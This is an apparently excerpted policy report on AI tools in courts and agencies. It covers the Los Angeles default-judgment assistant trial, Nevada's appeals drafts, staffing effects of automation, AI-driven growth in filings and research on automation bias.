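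Several critics expect referees to approve drafts too readily. Michele Evermore, a former official at the US Department of Labor, worried about referees who only have to tick a box and are under pressure to clear a backlog. Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will know they are the bottleneck in a process designed for speed. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and considered the Google platform itself secure, but warned that reviewers could trust the drafts too much.

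The end of the backlog has removed some of this pressure, and none of the accounts mentions a quota for referees. But Daly fears a slower change: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Sewell's assurance that a human reviews every case does not address this, because a referee who had grown comfortable would still sign every decision. The agency could test for this by occasionally putting a deliberate error in a draft and checking whether the referee notices it before the decision goes out.

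The state workers' union, Local 4041 of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, said that AI should never replace employees' "judgment, expertise, experience and skills", and that AI often invents facts and can produce biased results. In its award entry, DETR says the tool is meant to "empower, not replace" referees. Stanfield also described it as something of a training tool, because it can find a law a referee has never come across. This could help new referees, but they are also the least able to tell when the tool has found the wrong law.

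DETR's most specific replies concern data protection. Appeal files can contain Social Security numbers, tax records and medical details. The agency says that the contract denies Google access to information that identifies claimants and bars it from using confidential data for other purposes. The data must stay within the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. Neal remains uneasy about how much government data a few companies hold. Her bill to increase state oversight of AI failed in 2025, and she plans to introduce another in the 2027 session.

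DETR dropped a plan to use AI for invoices because the system did not deliver the promised benefits. Driscoll takes this as a bad sign for the appeals tool, but it also suggests that the agency judges such tools by their results. However, a wrong appeal decision is harder to spot than an invoice that doesn't add up, and it may go unnoticed unless the claimant challenges it.

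## AI-assisted review of default judgments in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt-collection cases. Its research attorneys, lawyers who prepare cases for the judges, have about four minutes to check each request. Researchers at Stanford University worked with the court to build the Default Assistant, which uses a large language model to check the same files and show the reviewer the evidence. Attorneys and judges still make the decisions.

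*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, audits the court's past decisions and reports a trial in which law students worked faster and more accurately with the tool than without it. When the paper was published in June 2026, a year-long study at the court was still being planned.

### What a debt buyer has to prove

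Suppose a woman stops paying her credit card bill. The bank eventually writes off the balance as a loss (the charge-off) and sells the debt to a debt buyer, a company that collects old debts for profit. That company sells it to another, which sues her for $3,000. She doesn't respond, so the company requests a default judgment, which would let it take part of her wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt-collection cases.

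California's Civil Code requires debt buyers to supply evidence even if the defendant does not respond, whereas a German payment-order court would not ask for it. The company must document the balance at charge-off, the date of the defendant's last payment and every sale of the debt, and it must sue within four years of the last payment. The average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned. The attorney has to verify over a dozen points, which the researchers grouped into seven requirements.

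### Errors in four-minute reviews

At four minutes per case, an attorney has less than five seconds per page. The researchers estimated the four minutes by comparing the weekly number of requests with the attorney hours set aside for them.

For the audit, law students re-examined 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. They spent about 14 minutes on each case. Three students checked every case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct.

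They found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late or missing evidence of who owned the debt. In 10%, the company had requested more than it claimed in its original complaint, so the court should have reduced the amount. In 32%, the company should have corrected its papers first. These shares can't be added together because one case can have several kinds of defect.

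The harm varies just as much. A company that corrects a missing address may well get the same judgment a few weeks later, while a debtor whose case is among the 4% can lose wages over a claim the court should have refused.

At a rate of 4%, 30,000 requests a year would lead to about 1,200 wrongly granted judgments. But the 4% is based on only about eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 8%. An earlier version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covered 100 granted cases and found that 4% needed a reduction. The share needing a reduction more than doubled when the researchers enlarged the audit.

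The audit also included 92 cases that the researchers sampled from all requests, whether or not the court had granted them. Six had major defects, but the court refused none of the 92 on the audited requirements. It seems to have stopped almost no requests over those requirements. Its review may have caught other problems, and the researchers had removed two cases from their original sample because the court had rejected them earlier for administrative errors.

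### How the Default Assistant checks a file

The tool first uses text recognition to convert the PDFs, including scans, into text that keeps the layout of tables. It stores each page separately with a list of numbers that represents the page's content, so that it can search by meaning as well as by exact words.

For each point on the checklist, the tool retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then picks out the sentences and tables that relate to that point. An ordinary search program looks for these quotations in the original file, replaces them with the file's exact wording and discards any it cannot find. The model then receives the remaining quotations and writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and citations.

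In the credit card case, the tool might quote the sentence in the complaint that gives the date of the last payment, and an account statement that confirms it. The reviewer can open the cited page, see the highlighted passage and compare the date with the day the company sued. The requirement fails if any one of these points fails.

The search for quotations prevents the model from inventing evidence. The model can still misinterpret a genuine quotation, or miss a contradictory statement on a page that the tool did not retrieve. The second mistake is harder to catch, because a reviewer can check a citation in seconds but has to read the file to find a statement the model missed. The researchers report that the tool rarely failed to retrieve relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop it. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably misinterpret quotations less often.

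### The trial with 66 law students

The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a course they had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to two groups in separate rooms. Each student received 12 cases, drawn from the 168 that the researchers had not used to develop the tool. Both groups had the same files, checklist and ten-minute countdown, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations. The analysis covers 204 reviews per group, or 408 of the 792 possible if all 66 students had reviewed all 12 of their cases.

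With the tool, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, so errors fell by nearly half. The average time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%.

| Requirement | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment documented and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance at charge-off documented | 86% | 95% | 30% |
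| Debtor's last known address documented | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Every sale of the debt documented | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Contract or statement shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration by someone who knows the records | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested does not exceed the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant only for the first three requirements. For these, a reviewer must search many pages for a particular fact, and checking a fact the tool has found is much quicker than finding it. Tracing the sales of a debt takes more reasoning, and the time saved there could be due to chance, as could the 7% for the debtor's agreement.

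Even at 94% accuracy per requirement, many reviews would contain a mistake, and one wrong answer out of seven can change the outcome. If errors on the seven requirements were independent, students would have got all seven right in about 42% of cases without the tool and 63% with it. Errors probably cluster in difficult files, so the real shares should be higher.

Some of these mistakes may be disagreements about the right answer. When two of the auditors independently checked the date of the last payment, they agreed in 88% of cases, which is also the accuracy of the students who had the tool.

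### Missed defects and false alarms

Students who worked without the tool wrongly reported a major defect in 18% of the cases that had none, compared with 9% for students who had the tool. The gain in finding real major defects was much smaller. Only 11 reviews in each group involved such a defect, and students caught it in 8 of them without the tool and 9 with it.

Results were better in cases where the company asked for too much. Students with the tool noticed the excess in 17 of 18 reviews, compared with 11 without it. They also raised slightly more false alarms, so overall accuracy on that requirement hardly changed.

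The trial's clearest benefit is fewer wrongful rejections, which Los Angeles needs less at present because its court refuses almost no requests for default judgment. The court would need this benefit as soon as its attorneys became stricter. Even with the tool, 43% of the students' rejections over the last payment date were wrong, and each such rejection would delay a company with a valid claim and give the court more work.

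Worledge and colleagues suggest that the tool could help the court find more defects than the trial implies, because the students were already far more likely than the court to reject cases. This is plausible, but an attorney used to granting every request might dismiss the tool's warnings. A trial with law students can't show which would happen.

### Reliance on wrong recommendations

When the tool was wrong, students who saw its recommendation gave the right answer slightly less often across the requirements than students who did not see it. This is a sign of automation bias, although the students who saw the recommendation still caught most of the tool's mistakes. The harm was smaller than the benefit from correct recommendations, which were far more common.

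The tool alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, averaging about 93%. Students using the tool averaged about one percentage point higher. They were three points more accurate than the tool on the debtor's address but two points less accurate on the amount requested, because they overruled some correct recommendations. Their overall advantage over the tool alone was not statistically significant.

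Human review therefore added little to average accuracy in this trial. But the trial did not measure a person's ability to notice problems that aren't on the checklist, such as a signature that looks forged. A court under pressure could still use the result to argue for letting the software decide by itself.

### The test with changed names

To test for bias, the researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that Americans tend to associate with a particular race and gender. They used names for eight groups, such as Black women and Asian men, and ran every case through the tool once for each group.

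Average accuracy differed by at most 0.76 percentage points between the groups compared. The researchers also tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore and ruled out any larger than two points, which is stronger evidence of similar accuracy than failing to find a difference.

The researchers changed only names, not addresses or patterns of purchases, which can also hint at a person's race or income. They also tested the software alone, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers treat defendants equally when they decide which recommendations to overrule.

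### Students, a checklist and ten minutes

The trial differed from work at the court in ways that could have made the tool look better or worse. The students were new to these cases, while court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. An experienced attorney knows where a particular debt buyer puts the account statement, so the tool might save her less time, but she may be quicker to spot a bad recommendation.

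The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that is not part of the court's standard procedure. Both would have helped the group without the tool, and may have reduced the measured gain in accuracy. With only four minutes per case, reviewers without the tool might miss more, but the tool might not save time if both groups used all four minutes. When a student's ten minutes ran out, the website also marked any requirement the student had not reached as satisfied, which counted as accepting the company's evidence.

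The checklist may be valuable by itself. Students without the tool caught most of the major defects, while the court caught none of the six major defects in its 92 requests. The comparison is rough because the students had more time and had just completed a course on finding such defects. The court could introduce a printed checklist immediately at almost no cost. A field study would need a checklist-only group to measure how much the AI adds.

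The trial also consisted of a single four-hour session. Over several months, attorneys might learn which recommendations to distrust, or they might stop opening the citations.

### A careful review in about four minutes

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the staff time the court would need for careful review. The tool saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%, which implies that each requirement took about 49 seconds without the tool and 37 with it. A case with seven requirements would therefore take about 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. The table applies these times to 30,000 requests, counting only the research attorneys who review them and assuming 1,600 hours a year per post.

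| Type of review | Minutes per case | Hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's present review | 4 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Checklist without the tool | 5.8 | 2,900 | 1.8 |
| Checklist with the tool | 4.3 | 2,150 | 1.3 |
| Audit by one student | 14.1 | 7,050 | 4.4 |

With the tool, a review like the students' would take only slightly longer than the court's current review, which is probably the best argument for the tool. The estimate assumes that attorneys would work at the students' pace and leaves out any time spent on a case before turning to the requirements.

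The table also shows that the task is small for a court with nearly 600 judicial officers. About half an extra post would be enough for the checklist without the tool, and about three extra posts would cover one audit-style check of every request. In Stanford Law School's *Justice for All*, Daniel Bernal, one of the researchers, says that his team needed over 30 minutes per case when it first checked all the documents the law requires. At that speed, the court would need more than nine posts for this more thorough review.

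So a shortage of attorneys does not fully explain four-minute reviews. The court has also chosen how to use the attorneys it has.

### Better reviews or more cases

The court could use the tool to handle more cases instead of reviewing each one better. If the 25.9% time saving applied to the court's current four-minute reviews, each would take about three minutes, and the same attorneys could process around 40,000 requests a year. Nobody has tested how well people check the tool's recommendations at that speed.

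The Los Angeles court will face pressure to use AI in reviewing default judgments, because its collection cases have risen since 2022 and debt buyers may use AI to file even more. Other Californians already draft lawsuits with AI, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

Better review would also add to the court's work. If attorneys sent back the 32% of requests that need correcting, and the companies all filed again, the court would have 9,600 second reviews a year. At 4.3 minutes each, these would take about 690 hours, nearly all of the about 750 hours the tool saves compared with the checklist alone.

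The judge Karin Schwartz, in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), proposes that plaintiffs' lawyers run their papers through a similar tool before filing, so that a judge would no longer be the first person to discover a missing document. This would work for honest omissions, but it might also help a company make weak evidence look complete, so the court would still have to compare the company's claims with its records.

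Schwartz argues that the time AI saves could let judges give more attention to questions that need judgment. Some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, or second-hand evidence, in debt cases, even though it would make manual review more laborious. A tool that finds the relevant declarations quickly would reduce that extra work.

She also warns that a shared tool can repeat one mistake across an entire court. For example, it could misread the date on a template that a large debt buyer uses for every claim. The researchers designed the tool so that programmers can change one requirement without rebuilding the others. They acknowledge that the court would still need technical staff whenever the law changed, which could make the court slower to adapt.

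The same method might help with evictions, where staff must compare the sum a landlord claims with leases and rent records. In 2023, the court issued default judgments in 32% of its eviction cases. The court's partnership with Stanford began with evictions, and researchers analysed about 150,000 filings and interviewed more than 100 court users (Stanford University, 2026). The researchers have not yet tested the Default Assistant on evictions, where an error can cause a family to lose its home.

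### A separate AI tool for judges

In February 2026, the court began piloting a different tool, made by the company Learned Hand. It summarises motions, does legal research and drafts tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often prepare before a hearing. Its output links to the documents in the case file. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys have access to the tool under a contract worth about $314,000.

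In announcing the pilot, Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia promised that the tool would not compromise the independence of judicial decisions. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that any use of AI was limited to "administrative or research support". A draft ruling goes further than research in the usual sense, since it includes a proposed outcome and the reasons for it.

The court's accounts of how judges use the tool are hard to reconcile. The announcement described judges preparing for "cases before them", but a spokesperson later told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, separately from live cases. The spokesperson added that the court was months or even years from using such a tool. The contract, however, allows tests on live cases.

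Using decided motions protects the parties and lets the court compare each draft with the actual ruling. But because the judge has already ruled, it can't show whether drafts influence judges, which is the main worry of the tool's critics. *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026) reports that Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, fears a draft could predispose a judge to a result. The court could test for this in a trial like the one at Stanford, by giving the same undecided practice motions to some judges with a draft and to others without one.

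Kralik, a retired judge of the court, also objects to comparing the tool to a human law clerk. He could train a research attorney in his own approach, or ignore her work if it was poor, while a shared program gives every judge the same reading of a case. He thinks California needs at least 100 more judges, and that courts should tell the parties when a judge has used such a program.

Lawrence Riff, a supervising judge, responded in a letter to the Daily Journal, *Los Angeles Superior Court* (2026), that human judges will always make the decisions. His assurance, like the one in Nevada, does not settle whether the parties should know about the AI draft. The court's policy requires disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who edits a draft does not have to mention it.

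The court says it evaluates the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. It has not published an error rate. CalMatters found that the contract also covers criminal motions to exclude evidence and to challenge a conviction or sentence after trial. Slayton said the court would not extend the tool beyond civil cases until its leaders were comfortable with the results, but officials would not describe the criteria for that decision in detail.

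## Whether higher output has reduced staff

Posts clearly fell in only two of the eight cases, Michigan's unemployment agency and the German payment-order court in Coburg. Michigan made its cuts before the software worked, and the Coburg court lost most of its payment-order applications over the same period. In the table, "no figure" means that the published accounts don't give one.

| Case | What the figures count | Output before | Output after | Posts before | Posts after | Who supplied the figures |
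|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coburg | Payment-order applications a year; all posts | 1,485,559 (2004) | 644,352 (2020) | 117 | 73 | State auditors |
| Michigan | Fraud cases a year; all agency staff | 10,535 (2012) | 23,385 (2014), many of them wrong | About 1,200 | About 800 | The state; posts estimated from press reports |
| Robodebt | Reviews started | 20,000 a year | 20,000 a week | No figure | No figure | The minister |
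| Trelleborg | Benefit applications; caseworkers | No figure | Over 300 a month | 11 (doubtful) | 3 (doubtful) | The vendor; a foundation citing an earlier publication |
| Tarrant County | Filings a year in three courts | No figure | 93,593, of which software handled 18,358 | No figure | No figure | Tyler Technologies, the vendor |
| Shenzhen | Cases per judge a year; civil and commercial judges | 495 (2024) | 744 (2025) | About 670 (2023) | About 590 (2024); no figure for assistants | The court; judges estimated from its output |
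| Nevada | Appeal decisions; referees | No figure | Tool not launched by March 2026 | No figure | No figure | None |
| Los Angeles | Default-judgment requests a year; reviewing attorneys | Up to 30,000 | Tool tested only in a trial | About 1.3 | No change yet | Researchers; posts estimated from review times |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. Coburg is the only case in which an independent auditor counted both the work and the posts. Most of the other figures come from officials or vendors with an interest in the software's success.

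### Cuts, transfers and larger caseloads

Michigan's agency cut its staff before MiDAS had saved any time, so its managers were at most counting on future savings. Robodebt's planners also expected to need few staff, but the department brought in short-term workers.

In Coburg, the number of posts fell as automation advanced, and software explains part of the drop. If staff took seven minutes to type in a paper application, as in Stuttgart, and worked 1,600 hours a year, this task occupied about 42 full-time posts in 2004 and fewer than one in 2020. About 24 of those posts would have become unnecessary anyway because applications fell. About 17 more became unnecessary because creditors stopped filing on paper and now enter the data themselves. This estimate is rough, since a scanner may have read some of the paper forms.

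Sweden's Social Insurance Agency also had fewer posts after automating, with 160 fewer for parental benefit in 2017 than in 2013. Some of the employees in those posts may have moved to work on other benefits.

Trelleborg and Shanghai moved staff to other work. Trelleborg's caseworkers went from checking forms to helping people find jobs, and Shanghai's clerks went from taking notes to preparing trials.

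In Dallas and Shenzhen, the main change was that each member of staff handled more cases. In Dallas, filings had surged after Texas made electronic filing compulsory in 2014, according to Tyler Technologies, so the software made up for an existing shortfall in staff capacity.

### Where the saved hours go

An office's workload is the number of cases multiplied by the staff time each one takes. If software cuts the time per case by a share *s*, the workload returns to its old level once cases increase by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). In the Los Angeles trial, the tool cut review time by 26%, so a 35% increase in requests would use up the saving. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) cites preliminary results with a larger saving of 33%, which a 49% increase in requests would use up.

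Staff can also use the saved time to clear backlogs, cover vacancies and check drafts, and each person usually saves only a little. If software saves each of 20 clerks two hours a week, the office gains the equivalent of one post, but the manager would have to redistribute the work before cutting one.

### Employment claims in the United Kingdom

Employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal or discrimination. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the tribunals received 14,000 single claims (those brought by one worker rather than a group) between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. They completed 6,100, which was 6% fewer than a year earlier, so the clearance rate was about 44%. At the end of June, 70,000 single claims were open, although the ministry thinks this count may be about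 3% too high.

The tribunals would have to complete 2.3 times as many claims with the same staff just to keep up with new ones, so software would have to more than double each employee's output before the tribunals had staff to spare. Even if no more claims arrived, clearing the open ones would take nearly three years at the current rate.

AI may be contributing to the rise, because a worker can now ask a chatbot whether she has a case and have it draft the claim. The evidence is anecdotal. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, told a meeting in March 2026 that judges saw AI as a possible factor in more complex claims. He described that view as anecdotal and said the rise in the number of claims had no obvious explanation. His Scottish counterpart, Susan Walker,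 described large amounts of correspondence from people without lawyers, often written with AI. That month a justice minister told Parliament that the government had not formally assessed AI's effect on the caseload (Parallel Parliament's *Employment Tribunals Service* (2026)).

Other official figures show that demand was rising before claims reached the tribunals. Workers normally have to notify Acas, the state conciliation service, before they can claim. Acas's *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* records a 40% rise in individual cases between July 2023 and September 2025. The spread of chatbots could explain this rise, but so could worsening relations at work. Appeals over social security benefits rose even faster than employment claims, by 55% in a year, while immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21%. If easier drafting were the main cause,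 we might expect all three to rise.

The government has responded by trying to recruit 36 employment judges, but it found only 25.5 full-time equivalents, with the whole shortfall in London, according to didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026). The law firm expects a five-day hearing in south London to take place in 2029. Osborne Clarke's *Employment and pensions* reports that the government estimates the Employment Rights Act 2025 will add 17% to the cases that Acas and the tribunals handle.

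### Debt buyers and cheaper lawsuits

In American state courts, the growth in cases comes largely from companies. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that in the four states with data, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 and accounted for 23% of all debt suits. GBH (2026) reports that LVNV and two other debt buyers filed more than half of all consumer debt cases in Massachusetts in 2025.

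The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) has suggested that AI is part of the reason for the rise in debt suits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that contract cases, which include debt suits, rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil cases did not rise in the same way despite similar economic conditions. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, which is evidence that language models did not cause the first increase. Consumer debt has also reached record levels, and debt suits are more sensitive to household debt than most civil cases are.

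Older kinds of software may matter more. In The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom said that technology lets debt buyers analyse large batches of overdue accounts and profit from smaller debts. "It’s incredibly easy, and the marginal cost has gone down," he said. A company that can prepare a claim for a few dollars will sue over debts it would once have written off, and the court still has to process each claim.

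Courts are beginning to fall behind. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that, in preliminary data from about 20 states and territories, contract filings rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, and clearance rates declined after several years of improvement. It does not name AI as a cause, and Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* says state courts can't be certain how many new filings AI has generated.

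### People without lawyers in federal courts

The best research on AI and demand concerns people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party had stayed around 11% for years, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a claimant mainly has to give a well-organised account of events. There was no increase in patent and securities cases.

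*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares filings before and after the release of ChatGPT. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, a rise of 54.7%. Filings by represented plaintiffs fell by 3.2%, so the federal courts' total workload, measured by number of cases alone, rose by only 2.9%.

The work may still have grown considerably. Every motion, response and order adds an entry to the docket, and Shah and Levy found that entries in the first six months of self-represented cases had risen by 158% per court by mid-2025. Judges also have to read self-represented litigants' filings generously and often explain procedure to them. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, so extra work does not quickly lead to extra posts.

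Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to the chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy call their work descriptive. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that self-represented filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law also drive people to court. It points out that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, around the last major recession.

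These are serious alternatives, but Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards. Controlling for the pandemic made almost no difference.

The response also questions the reliability of the program that Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written text, partly because the benchmark they cite for it did not include legal documents. Shah and Levy's own test partly addresses this objection, since the program wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints that predated the chatbots. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. It may still miss AI text that a person has reworded. Cohen-Sasson used a different method and estimated that AI accounted for a net 13.9% of freely drafted complaints in two large categories. That share is too small to explain the whole increase, unless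 many people used AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

Easier filing has not made these plaintiffs more successful. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that seemed to be AI-written and 53.6% of the others, although the first group cited more law.

### What court staff expect

The Thomson Reuters Institute and NCSC surveyed 116 judges and other court professionals for the institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026). On average, respondents expected AI to save them three hours a week this year and more than nine within five years. Judges and law clerks expected to save a little over two hours a week this year and eight within five years.

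American courts expect to save nine hours per worker each week, but they expect this to take five years. Nine hours is 22.5% of a 40-hour week, so the same staff could handle about 29% more cases. British employment tribunals received 28% more single claims in one year. If American caseloads grew at a similar rate, the whole saving would cover only one year's increase. They may not, because state caseloads fell by 27% between 2012 and 2024 and remain below their pre-pandemic level.

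The nine hours are also a guess. Only about one in ten respondents said their court had built AI into its work, and most AI users relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. The previous year's survey, cited in *Reducing invisible burdens in court administration through automation* (Brunette, 2025), already forecast savings of up to nine hours within five years. It also found that 91% of court staff worked more than 40 hours a week and 57% did not have enough time for their work. The first hours AI saves may therefore just shorten the working week.

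Few respondents named widespread job loss as their biggest worry about AI. Staff shortages are a more immediate problem for many of them. In the past year, 59% reported shortages, down from 68% in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025). Respondents planned to spend the saved time on research, planning and preparing for hearings. But they don't set their courts' budgets, and a legislature looking for savings may treat nine spare hours a week as a reason to cut staff.

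One judge in the survey lost a clerk because of funding and now uses AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare cases with the law. The software did not cause that cut, but it may weaken the judge's case for restoring the position.

The Los Angeles court has repeatedly told unions that it is not using AI to replace staff, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. This assurance is weaker protection than a clause in a labour contract, and it does not necessarily stop the court from leaving posts empty when people retire or resign. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, has described staff departures as a separate challenge (Thomson Reuters Institute).

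### AI in the Crown Court

The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). In June 2026 the government announced AI assistants for legal research and case analysis, which it will test in controlled settings before any use in court. Judges also plan to use a tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings.

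The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, gives a figure for time saved only for a different tool, which transcribes probation officers' meetings with offenders. Every probation officer now has this tool, and it could free "18,750 calendar days" a year. That equals about 88 full-time posts if the ministry means working days of 7.5 hours, or about 281 if it means 24-hour days. The ministry wants officers to spend the time supervising offenders. It is also testing a similar tool with immigration and asylum judges.

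The government presents automation as help for staff. The Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, spoke of AI "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", the Law Gazette reports. HMCTS told lawyers' representatives in March 2026 that its plans for AI and automation in its national service centres had no headcount reduction targets (HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair’s Summary* (2026)). One planned program, which sorts emails, should save 7% of the time staff now spend routing them by hand. The government has also lifted the limit on Crown Court sitting days, which will require more staff time in courtrooms. The backlog makes large staff cuts there unlikely for the next few years, but service centres that handle mostly routine enquiries are less protected.

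### Where new staff learn the work

Total headcount can stay the same even as the posts where people learn the job disappear. A new clerk learns to recognise documents by entering hundreds of them, and a new caseworker learns the rules on simple claims before taking on a file with contradictory information. Software takes over this routine work first. An office that then hires only experienced people will eventually have trouble finding them.

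The loss of trainee and entry-level posts is so far mostly a worry, since none of the eight cases includes a count of these posts before and after automation. In the 2026 survey, a third of respondents named the loss of professional skills through over-reliance on AI as their greatest concern, ahead of fake evidence and job losses. Clerks are already the hardest staff to recruit and keep, and 72% of the respondents who reported shortages expected to be short of clerks in the coming year. Automating data entry, which respondents rated the most error-prone task, would relieve the remaining clerks and might make the job more attractive, but it would also leave newcomers with harder work from the first day.

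Agencies can have new staff decide some routine cases without AI as training, and may lose little time by doing so. The Nevada agency estimates that an AI draft saves almost no time on the simplest appeals. New referees could write those decisions themselves and learn how to judge a draft before they have to sign one.

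## How well people check machine recommendations

People who check a machine's recommendations miss some of its mistakes, and studies disagree on whether reviewers mostly trust machines too much or too little. Research in aviation and in laboratories has found automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, while judges who receive risk scores often disregard them. Most of these studies concern alerts and scores, and there is much less evidence on finished drafts, which courts and agencies increasingly ask their staff to check.

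### Automation bias in cockpits and laboratories

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An officer whose software flags suspicious benefit claims makes an error of omission if she pays a false claim because the software did not flag it. She makes an error of commission if she refuses an honest claim because the software flagged it, even though a payslip in the file clears the claimant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people have made both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and there is also evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis.

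*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. It also describes London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Laboratory studies may overstate the bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. About half of the nine used online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as possible and had no stake in the results of tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies doesn't quite add up, but the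 pattern is plausible.

### Judges who disregard risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores and concludes that they have had modest effects at most. Judges often override them, and the review finds no sign of over-reliance.

Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders statewide in 2002, hoping to divert the lowest-risk 25% from prison or jail. If a defendant scores below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were almost equally risky but did not get the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points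 less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The recommendation to divert therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the defendants who received it. They also seemed to use the scores less over time. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

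Judges in Virginia made many overrides for reasons that had little to do with mistakes in the score. Young defendants get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' risk of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 4. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Judges could also override the tool easily, because they had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the state's guidelines, and the recommendation widened the range that the guidelines allowed.

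Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give most weight to the first randomised trial of risk scores in a court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without one. If the two groups were equal in size, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in error rates of three or four percentage points. The 70% is hard to interpret by itself, because judges without a score might have made the recommended decision in, say, 65% of cases.

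Other evidence points to larger effects. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, which the review also covers, found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts introduced risk tools. The review calls this a small reduction, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate is weak. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

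### Why both findings may be right

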